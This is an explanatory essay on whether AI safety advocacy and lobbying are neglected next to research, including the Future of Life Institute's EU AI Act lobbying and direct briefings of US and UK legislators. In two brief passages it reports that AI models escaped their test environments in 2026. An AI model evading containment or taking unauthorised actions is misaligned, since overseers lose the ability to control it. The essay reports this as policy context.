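# Whether AI policy advocacy and lobbying are neglected relative to research

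## The claim that AI safety does too much research and too little lobbying

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether policy advocacy gets too little of their time and money compared with research. The dispute sharpened in 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and then its stronger model GPT-4 drew governments' attention to the subject. Several writers on the discussion sites Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong argued that their field studied the problem too much and spoke too little to lawmakers and the public. Others answered that advocates had nothing precise to ask for, or that campaigns would draw people away from the research that campaigns depend on.

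The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, non-profits and company staff who want to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Much of it grew out of LessWrong's readership and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a career. A few funders pay for a large share of the work, so their preferences influence what work gets done. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the funder that comes up most in this dispute.

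"Research" covers two activities that people in this debate often fail to distinguish. Technical safety research aims to make AI systems themselves safe. Most of the writers below call it "alignment", meaning the effort to get systems to do what their designers intend. Governance research studies which laws, institutions and company practices would reduce the risk. Advocacy is work to win support for a policy from decision-makers or the public, through campaigns, media work or lobbying. Lobbying is direct contact with officials or their staff to influence a particular law or decision. Legal definitions of lobbying are narrower, and differ between the United States and the European Union. A policy ask is the specific measure an advocate requests.

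### Few people is not enough

In this debate, a field is neglected if it gets few people or little money relative to what the work could achieve. Counting the people in a field is easier than estimating what their work could achieve. A 2025 count by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, found between three and four researchers for each advocate in US AI governance. That ratio describes how people spend their time now, so it can't by itself determine whether a new recruit should choose research or advocacy.

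Someone choosing between research and advocacy needs to know the marginal value of each, meaning the good that one more person or dollar would do given what everyone else already spends. Marginal value is often higher in a neglected field because the best opportunities are still open, but a field can also be neglected because the work rarely succeeds. Advocacy can also do harm that a dull research paper seldom does, for instance by tying an issue to one political party or helping to pass a bad law that is hard to repeal.

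The size of the possible harm from advocacy can change whether an extra advocate or an extra researcher does more good on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra researcher reliably does 1 unit of good, while an extra advocate has a 10% chance of doing 30 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 25 units of harm. The advocate then does 0.5 units of good on average, less than the researcher, however rare advocates are. If the possible harm were only 5 units, the advocate's average would rise to 2.5, even with the same number of advocates. It is therefore a separate question whether few people do advocacy, whether one more advocate would do more good than one more researcher, and whether advocacy can do harm, and evidence on one may not settle the others.

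### Elmore's case for going to the public

Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy and later ran the campaign group PauseAI US, made the fullest early case for more advocacy in 2023, during an EA Forum debate week on pausing AI. Elmore wanted a global, indefinite halt to developing frontier models, the most capable systems, until it was safe to proceed. Elmore's argument distinguished "inside game", which works within the institutions one hopes to change, from "outside game", which puts pressure on them from outside. AI safety had started with inside game, with people taking jobs at AI companies or in government, because the public would have dismissed talk of AI risk as science fiction. Elmore argued that once this was no longer true, the field was neglecting half of its available tactics.

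Polls suggested that this was no longer true. In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, and the pollster YouGov reported that 76% of US adults worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence, 82% wanted developers to go slowly and deliberately, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. That spring the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that lobbies and campaigns on AI risk, had published an open letter calling for a pause. The following week YouGov found 58–61% support for one, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the poll. In late August, 58% backed a six-month pause, which is much shorter than the indefinite moratorium Elmore had in mind.

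AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found similar agreement: 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Its sample and questions differ from those of the 2023 poll, so the two do not establish a trend. Both polls also asked about AI directly, which does not show whether people would vote on it. Charbel Raphael, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, pointed out in *The current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026) that AI was absent from a February 2025 Pew ranking of 24 national problems and was named by only about 1% of Americans when Gallup asked for the most important one, though the issue's prominence was rising fast. An advocate could see this as a reason to work on making AI a higher priority for voters, while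 a sceptic could conclude that politicians may safely ignore the public's support for safety rules.

Elmore argued that public support would put pressure on politicians, which would lead to stronger laws and prompt companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily to protect their image. Elmore also counted delay as a gain. US environmental law requires federal agencies to assess the effects of certain projects before construction, and Elmore cited an average of 3.4 years to complete an assessment. Anyone who thought disaster might be five years away would welcome a delay of a few years in AI development.

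Advocacy draws on different skills from research, so it can recruit people who would never have done alignment or governance research. Elmore, for example, had not worked on AI safety before pause advocacy became an option. Advocacy also costs little, since protests and open letters take more effort than money. If this is right, much of the supposed trade-off between advocacy and research disappears, because a new campaigner needs some funding but doesn't take a researcher away from the field. This supports adding advocates, but has little bearing on whether existing researchers should switch. Elmore conceded that advocacy could do serious harm by making AI risk a partisan issue, but replied that AI would become political whether or not the safety community took part.

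### Two later versions, with different targets

In December 2023, Akash Wasil, who had spent part of that year meeting congressional staff, responded to an overview of the EU's AI Act by Trevor Levin, who had recently joined Open Philanthropy. Wasil thought the overview left out the politics. Drafts of the Act had covered foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, until France and Germany changed position under lobbying from two AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Spain led the countries that wanted to keep the models in, and public figures including FLI's Max Tegmark tried to influence the outcome through open letters, op-eds and private persuasion. Wasil found it "quite plausible" that many readers would do more good at the margin in advocacy and communications than in research and policy development. Wasil also thought Open Philanthropy had helped create the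 imbalance between research and advocacy, because its wariness of campaigns and lobbying shaped both where the money went and what the community respected.

Wasil admitted that the effect of any one campaign is hard to know and that the comment offered no compelling evidence for its criticism of funders. The episode shows that political pressure, including from the companies, could influence a major law late in the process. It is unclear how much one more campaigner would have added when well-known people were already involved.

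Six months later, on 11 June 2024, sammyboiz (2024) made a similar complaint for quite different reasons in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*. According to the post, much alignment research also makes AI more capable, which brings the danger closer, and outsiders lack access to the most advanced models. Even if someone finds a safeguard, a company in a race may decline to adopt it if it would slow the company down. For these reasons, sammyboiz urged readers to press for a pause, a slowdown or a treaty, and recommended PauseAI, where volunteers put up posters and write letters.

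All three reasons count against technical research but not against governance research. A study of how to license large computing clusters does not speed up AI or require access to a frontier model. Someone could therefore accept everything in the June 2024 post and still reject Wasil's claim, which contrasted advocacy with policy work. Elmore contrasted public pressure with both technical alignment and the quiet pursuit of influence in government. The post, Wasil and Elmore all call for more advocacy, but they differ on which work it should draw effort from.

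The discussion under the June post showed that advice to do more advocacy is incomplete without a specific aim. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, disputed the premise that alignment had turned out harder than expected, arguing that the language models of the day mostly did what users wanted and did not resist shutdown. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, said this also favoured governance, because alignment needs less help if it is easy. Barnett agreed that the conclusion could survive, but said governance should create ways to delay AI if alignment is hard and concentrate on misuse and war if it is easy.

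sammyboiz set aside at the outset the fact that effective altruists tend to have technical skills, but for an individual, those skills may decide the choice between research and advocacy. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, posting as richard_ngo, wrote that the difference between a great and a mediocre fit outweighs most other differences in impact between jobs in the field. If so, a ranking of advocacy above research can help a funder choose what to expand, but is of little use to a gifted engineer with no taste for politics.

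### Did advocates have anything to ask for?

The main early reply was that lobbyists need something specific to ask for, and the field had few such requests. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had described this difficulty in July 2021 in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (lukeprog 2021). After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which "intermediate goals", such as particular policies, would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. This is worse for an advocate than having no ideas, because a successful campaign for the wrong goal does harm. Muehlhauser advised building skills and credibility for a later period when the important decisions would come, and Open Philanthropy supported advocacy only for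 the few goals it thought clearly worth pursuing.

MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) then tried to reduce the confusion with *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In late 2022, they asked 229 people with knowledge of the subject how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The length of the list suggests that the field had many possible goals but lacked confidence in any of them.

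By April 2023 Muehlhauser's position had shifted. "Much has changed since then," Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. The ideas included licences for developing frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety tests, mandatory incident reports and a means of shutting down large computing clusters quickly. Muehlhauser knew of none that had been worked out in enough detail for immediate use, though experts had begun drafting most of them, and cautioned that any of them might prove harmful on closer analysis. By July there were enough lists of this kind for an EA Forum post, *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, to collect them.

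Ngo and Wasil disagreed about how detailed a proposal must be to count as an ask, which determines whether a list like that qualifies as a set of asks. Ngo thought good concrete proposals were the bottleneck, and that public support would come by default as AI grew more powerful. If companies must pass safety tests, for example, someone had to specify the tests. Ngo wrote that advances in AI had already produced a great deal of political will "for free", and that the best the community could do with it was a flawed call for a six-month pause. Wasil replied that both proposals and support were in short supply, but that a request such as "create a federal agency for AI like the one for aviation" was specific enough to start gathering support. Laws often leave the details to a regulator, and people who know how to write them tend to join once the political will exists.

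Wasil's reply is persuasive for broad aims like licensing, where an agency can set the threshold later. It is less persuasive for measures that help only if the details are right. Muehlhauser gave the example of government funding for alignment research. If the law defines that research too loosely, the funding could widen the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can control.

Participants in a LessWrong discussion of Wasil's meetings with congressional staff had the same argument. One commenter said that the whole appeal of governance was that it was held back by execution, not research. Another disagreed, because until recently governance people had had very few policy asks, and recalled someone on a good track in government who quit for research because the community had nothing for them to push. A third participant thought the asks had since appeared not because researchers had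 finished the groundwork, but because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the topic prominent and officials suddenly wanted suggestions. Wasil similarly had the impression that people were mostly writing down thoughts they already had, and that Muehlhauser's list contained high-level ideas still far from the text of a bill.

This rejoinder weakens the defence of research, since it implies that the field could have produced proposals earlier had anyone wanted them. But it also weakens the case for advocacy. If product releases created the demand, rather than research or advocacy, then Ngo's expectation that support would arrive by itself looks more plausible. Preparation was still scarce. In replies to a 2023 LessWrong question, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one participant defended the lack of a plan by saying that the community had been tiny and that nobody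 could tell in advance which asks it would need. Another, who worked at an AI company, had expected the community's demands to grow gradually, and would have wanted more "huge asks" ready if the speed of the change had been foreseeable.

The objection has since lost much of its force. Charbel Raphael wrote in 2026 that many clear asks were ready, among them support for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice and for state regulations in the US, while an old and fairly cheap measure, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, had still not become law. *The bottleneck is political will not research*, the EA Forum version, states without hedging in its abstract that an extra unit of effort does more good in advocacy and engagement than in research. Charbel Raphael runs an organisation that does such work, and tells readers to discount the claim accordingly. The fact that a known ask has not been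 enacted is evidence that more analysis of it would add little, but it doesn't show that one more advocate would get it enacted.

### Levin's reply on where the effort should come from

Replying to Wasil in December 2023, Levin was sympathetic to the idea that the community gave too little serious thought to ambitious advocacy, but found it "far from clear" that effort should have moved to public communication from the policy research that identified the solutions, or from work on the ground in Brussels. Public communication and policy research depend on each other, since a campaign to keep foundation models in the AI Act is worth more if somebody has already worked out what the Act should require of them. Work in Brussels presumably included talking to officials, so Levin was partly defending lobbying against a shift towards public campaigns.

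Levin responded to the funding complaint by saying that Open Philanthropy was fairly keen on advocacy but had needed time to hire staff who could judge it. Wasil answered that outsiders saw the funder passing over some of the main existing groups and did not know why. Levin then named two recipients of its advocacy money, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and the policy writer Sam Hammond, and added that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how much Open Philanthropy could explain in public. Levin cared more about whether people were good at their kind of advocacy than about which kind they chose, so veterans of Congress should meet staffers and strong writers should write. Levin thought some of the most useful advocacy looks a lot like research, as when someone takes an idea that only alignment specialists can follow and explains it rigorously enough for policymakers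 to criticise or adopt. A comparison of staff numbers would probably count that person as a researcher.

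## The Future of Life Institute's lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Max Tegmark's organisation, FLI, had been lobbying on the AI Act for more than two years when Wasil named him among the people fighting to keep foundation models in the Act. FLI started well before ChatGPT made the subject popular, so its record in Brussels is a reasonable test of how much a small group of advocates can influence a law.

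### Staff and money

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as talks on the EU AI Act were beginning. According to NEWS.am's summary of a late-2022 Politico article, Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who led FLI's European policy work, chose AI policy because it looked both effective and underserved. The team then had three members. Brakel is now Global Director of Policy, and Risto Uuk, who began as a policy researcher, is Head of European Policy and Research. FLI's *Our people* page lists 20 policy staff in 2026. Most of those besides Brakel and Uuk work on American politics, the UN, military AI or specific countries outside the EU.

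In early 2022, while FLI was recruiting a policy analyst, Uuk told readers of the EA Forum that the biggest bottleneck was how few people worked on these issues. The team had engaged with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other member states, but was too small to cover many more. Uuk also complained of a lack of policy research that took the longer term seriously and was still practical. His complaint is some evidence against the idea that the field had plenty of usable research.

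FLI declared €446,619 in lobbying spending for 2024 in the EU Transparency Register, including salaries and fees for a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*. The entry lists six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts. For the United States, congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* puts the total in lobbying filings at about $450,000 through March 2026, for work by the law firm Dentons US. The two sums are not directly comparable because the European one covers a single year and includes FLI's own staff, while the American one adds up more than a year of filings.

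Little of this money came from Open Philanthropy, the funder Wasil criticised, whose *Future of Life Institute* grant list shows $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020. Elon Musk paid for FLI's first research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI a large, unconditional donation in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. FLI says the donation partly serves as an endowment. Buterin expected FLI to get $10–25 million for the coins because few people were trading them, but it got roughly $500 million, according to a summary of The Block's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*. FLI spent $17.4 million on all its activities in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, so lobbying as the registers define it is a small part of its work. A tally of what the community's usual funders give to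 advocacy would leave out most of FLI's budget.

### How general-purpose AI got into the Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI by use, banning a few applications, setting strict rules for risky ones and leaving most alone. A large model that can write essays, code or medical advice has no single use, so it was unclear which rules would apply to it. By early 2022 the text under discussion would have exempted such models altogether.

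FLI wanted the company that builds the model to carry some of the duties. At a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022, Tegmark asked that general-purpose AI (GPAI), the Act's term for models usable for many tasks, be required to meet Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). Otherwise, Tegmark argued, liability would fall on the European firms that built products with the models and not on the American or Chinese firms that owned them. This was the kind of precise request that Muehlhauser had found scarce in 2021, and it could also appeal to legislators who had no interest in human extinction.

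FLI then ran a workshop on GPAI for parliamentary assistants, where Uuk explained what the systems were and offered concrete proposals. Uuk also co-wrote an op-ed for the news site Euractiv arguing that most obligations should fall on developers. In May 2022, France proposed bringing GPAI into the Act while it was chairing the Council, the body where member governments negotiate. Its text required accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and a risk management system. Jones (2022) announced the proposal in the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* under the heading "France backs major FLI position".

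Uuk and colleagues also built a website with the text of the Act, analyses and the latest developments. Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk* biography describes it as one of the top search results for the Act. Uuk's newsletter on the law comes out every two weeks and has more than 50,000 subscribers. Neither the website nor the newsletter is lobbying in the narrow sense, but they gave nearly everyone following the Act a reason to know about the tiny office, including people who disagreed with it.

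Industry lobbied for the opposite. According to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that it saw no need for a specific section on GPAI. The Council's compromise in late 2022 was to apply some requirements for high-risk systems to GPAI but leave the Commission to work out the difficult parts later.

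The release of ChatGPT at about the same time made Parliament more ambitious. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes what followed in *Byte by byte* (2023). In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. After heavy lobbying, Parliament chose a softer scheme in June, which would require developers of foundation models to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose AI-written content and summarise their use of copyrighted training data.

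FLI published its open letter in the same month as Benifei and Tudorache's proposal. The letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to a later FLI job advertisement that listed the letter among its achievements. No such pause followed. If the letter achieved anything, it changed what politicians and journalists were willing to discuss, which is much harder to measure.

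### The attempt to take foundation models out

By October 2023, negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by outside experts. Google asked them to reject the tier. Microsoft, which knew of the idea days before the press did, argued for regulating only that tier.

The more serious threat came from European governments. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. FLI's early success with the French government had not lasted, and France now opposed the kind of regulation it had proposed eighteen months earlier. In the meantime, the Paris start-up Mistral had launched and raised €105 million, with Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser, which gave France a company of its own to protect. Germany also had an AI company it hoped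 would succeed, Aleph Alpha.

The deal of 8 December 2023 kept general-purpose AI (GPAI) in the Act. All GPAI providers had to supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarize their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also had to evaluate them, test them adversarially by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and monitor serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. GPT-4 probably passed this threshold, but few other models did at the time.

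Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes this outcome as a defeat, because the deal severely weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code of practice. Levin, writing within days of the agreement, thought it a good sign that the EU had adopted fairly strong rules even after industry and its allies in government had mobilised. The two judged the deal against different baselines. It was weaker than Parliament's June text, but still a clear win for those who had resisted what France and Germany wanted in November.

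### What became of the rules

Lobbying continued over the code, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations. In March 2025, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would weaken some of its rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the drafting process sidelined civil society. The GPAI obligations still took effect in August 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission's AI Office set up a taskforce for the code's signatories, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter* (2026).

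A later law weakened the Act, but mainly outside its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Parliament backed its version of this simplification package by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, and the final law came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is built into other products. The Commission's powers over GPAI providers started on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, gain access to models for evaluation, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GPAI rules that FLI lobbied to add are therefore in force before the high-risk rules at the centre of the original proposal.

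Whether this matters for safety depends on whether EU rules can change what American companies do. Before the Act passed, an EA Forum contributor who worked on it described three possible failures: the EU might drive developers out of its market, fail to persuade other countries to copy it, or pass rules as ineffective as website cookie banners. The contributor thought ineffective rules were by far the most likely. Levin thought the EU had moderate leverage because it accounts for about 17% of the world economy. A company can release a more restricted chatbot in Europe, but it is unlikely to train a separate model for Europeans, so rules on training could have effects everywhere.

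According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late August 2026, asking how they test for cybersecurity risks and what stops their models from taking unauthorised actions. The requests came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. The companies are legally required to answer, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out in its *Dangerously close* newsletter, so Brussels has at least some hold over American labs. But the requests are only for information, and it is unclear whether any lab will train or release a model differently. Charbel Raphael, in *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, considers it entirely plausible that the AI Act will bring no meaningful penalties, because the EU has barely enforced its similar law on social media.

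### How much of this did FLI cause?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claims, fairly modestly, in its staff biography of Risto Uuk that he "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Politico reported in late 2022 that most people thought FLI was effective in Brussels, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative member Axel Voss, called the team pragmatic, with legal and technical expertise, if "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Praise from Voss's office carries some weight because Voss was sceptical of strict rules for ChatGPT.

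The order of events also supports FLI's case. France proposed covering GPAI six months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain how the issue first got into the text. The French wording matches what Tegmark had requested in March, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Article 15 already covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anyone extending the existing rules to GPAI might have picked the same words.

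Others besides FLI wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. At the March 2022 hearing, Catelijne Muller of the Dutch group ALLAI compared these models to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when nobody knows how a buyer will use them. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies and Stuart Russell also criticised the Act's approach, and Tudorache wanted as few exclusions as possible. Later, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation argued in a policy brief that general-purpose models must not be exempt, and more than 50 people and organisations signed it, according to MediaWell. Many of these people worried more about bias and corporate power than about extinction, and some would surely have argued for covering these models without FLI.

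FLI's influence was probably greatest in 2021 and 2022, when few people were working on general-purpose AI and a workshop could introduce assistants to the subject. By the end of 2023, heads of government were involved, Parliament had committed to a position, and any new open letter competed with many others. This supports the view that advocacy is most valuable while an issue is still obscure, which is less encouraging for people who join once it is in the news.

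Industry's larger presence is part of the case for more advocates. Charbel Raphael writes that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the Commission in 2023 as civil society did. The figure comes from *Byte by byte*, which counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials: 84 with companies and trade associations (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) puts industry's share at 86%. The gap was similar in Parliament, where industry had 185 of 277 recorded meetings and civil society had about one in ten.

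These counts are sound but incomplete. They miss the final weeks of bargaining, because the investigation appeared in November 2023, and they leave out the Council, for which no comparable data exist. Governments sympathetic to Mistral and Aleph Alpha nearly removed the rules on foundation models there. Meetings are also a poor measure of influence. Industry had most of them in 2023 and still didn't get foundation models out of the Act, though it did get weaker duties. The ratio does show that civil society had far fewer chances to make its case. The gap in money was even larger. The technology sector's declared EU lobbying budgets had reached €113 million a year, about 250 times what FLI declared for 2024, although the companies were lobbying on much besides AI.

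Levin attributed part of FLI's value to its effect on the work of The Future Society, another non-profit that worked on the Act. In September 2024, The Future Society had the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and had held seven high-level Commission meetings, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Levin thought that FLI's bold steps, such as the pause letter, started a public conversation and gave policymakers context, which made The Future Society's quieter policy discussions more productive. Levin had spoken to about a dozen people in European AI policy, so this was an informed impression, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, the value of one more advocate depends on the kind of work they do. A second group campaigning publicly might have added little in Brussels, while a second group able to discuss the Act's clauses might have added a lot.

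Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the safety community's talk of existential risk had helped technology companies by getting them access to politicians and drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. This criticism applies less to FLI because it asked for duties on model developers, which the big companies were trying to avoid, and had backed a statement on bias and discrimination by European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups.

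### Washington

FLI's early work in the United States was similarly technical. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* shows that in 2021 and 2022 FLI disclosed lobbying on government spending bills and the large science and competition bills then before Congress. FLI wanted more federal money for research on AI safety and ethics. It also took part in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's work on a voluntary risk framework, and later advertised for a US policy director to promote state laws, starting in California.

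These efforts gave the Future of Life Institute much less of a foothold in Washington than it had in Brussels, where it could push to amend a bill that was already moving. By 2024 industry lobbyists were gaining influence in Congress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" in an interview for Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said that being scared of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate, and wanted to know the specific threat.

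FLI has since put more effort into campaigning to the public. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that can outsmart humans, until it is safe and has public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that the first 700 or so signatories included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. FLI's Pro-Human Declaration of 2026 brought Bannon together with the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America, according to The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. FLI also spent $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, Military Space News reported. That is nearly 18 times the total lobbying spending in its US filings, but far less than the record $130 million that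 Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported for AI lobbying in 2025.

Tegmark told Time in 2026 that US policymaking had shifted more in three months than in the previous decade. He may well be right, but the summer also brought far more capable models, the escapes from test environments and an open letter from more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asking for tools to slow development. Any of these could have influenced officials without FLI's help. The federal measure from this period, an executive order of 2 June, set up voluntary testing of models before release, which is much less than FLI wants. FLI's influence on the order is harder to trace than its influence on the AI Act, where one can compare its requests with later drafts.

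Vitalik Buterin, FLI's biggest donor, has become one of its critics. Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying* reports that he no longer feels closely aligned with FLI, which he says has moved from the research-focused plan of 2021 to cultural and political campaigning. He fears that large, well-funded lobbying can produce fragile or authoritarian results, such as a ban on open-source AI that leaves one favoured developer in charge. FLI's alliance of left and right makes AI safety less likely to become the cause of a single party, the danger Elmore had conceded. But the alliance doesn't address Buterin's worry, because a bad law can pass with support from both sides.

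## Meeting legislators directly: skills, credibility and backlash

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil tried a much cheaper kind of lobbying than FLI's, without a permanent office or a bill to amend. Wasil had recently started working on governance at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, which was responding to a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. While sketching a licensing system for frontier models, Wasil began to wonder what policymakers would think of it and went to Washington to find out.

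### Wasil's meetings in Congress

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash Wasil and another LessWrong user, hath, describes how Wasil prepared for the meetings. Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk. Many thought such meetings were important and very neglected. Several encouraged Wasil to go, and one fairly prominent person told Wasil not to. This was a small group of Wasil's own contacts, but it is still fairly striking that people working on AI governance had so little contact with the legislature that would have to pass the laws.

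Wasil sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy, which led to about 50 to 70 meetings. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Many asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Few had strong views, and some were already worried, although Wasil had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. They were often glad that somebody else was working on the problem and didn't plan to work on it themselves.

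Many of them asked for draft legislation. Wasil had a paper of more than 20 pages but no bill, and later wished for a short draft, a one-page summary and business cards. These requests complicate Wasil's argument with Ngo about what counts as an ask. A broad aim may be enough to start a campaign, but a staffer with many other priorities wants something closer to a text the office can edit. Drafting that text takes legal skill and some settled policy research, so more meetings alone would not have satisfied these requests.

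Wasil estimated that about one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. About two staffers introduced Wasil to their members of Congress, and Wasil judged that about four, one Republican and three Democrats, both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along. Wasil thought the trip was valuable mainly for finding such allies, and introduced several of them to Thomas Larsen, who was then starting CAIP. Congress has not passed the licensing system that Wasil went to discuss.

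A commenter on the dialogue objected that Wasil had said nothing about congressional committees, where members negotiate most bills. The commenter added that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet, and that their staff are good at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees matter a great deal, since a chair can usually stop a bill by never bringing it up. Wasil had also recognised that polite staffers would never call a meeting a waste of time, and so gave more weight to introductions and requests to collaborate. The number of meetings is weak evidence of influence without details of who attended.

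### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has done the same kind of work for longer and counted the results more carefully. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes its briefings between late 2024 and May 2025 for members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a public statement that mentioned extinction risk and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI. One in three agreed, although staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

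García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026. The first ten were the hardest to get. Growth was steady up to 40 or 50, and then recruiting became easier as supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote in. If this pattern is general, a lobbyist's early results will make the work look less effective than it is, and a funder who judges too soon may withdraw funding just before recruiting gets easier.

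lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 supporters by May 2026, with about three staff briefing politicians in the UK, and ranked the campaign among the fastest of nine in Britain. The assessment discloses that its authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. It also starts the clock in December 2024, though García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Even with the earlier start, ControlAI gained about 75 supporters a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that also asked parliamentarians to back a specific position but relied on pressure from constituents. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, got 87 MPs in a year, while only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs. But the People's Pledge had a famous issue and well-connected leaders, and ControlAI started with no contacts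 in Parliament and a subject most members barely knew.

Getting from meetings and pledges to a law can take a large campaign and several years. One example in lgonza's comparison is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which had an estimated 10 to 20 parliamentary staff, a coalition of over 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to MPs. Britain had the Climate Change Act after three and a half years.

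In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. American staffers had wanted this kind of ready-made text from Wasil. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without government support.

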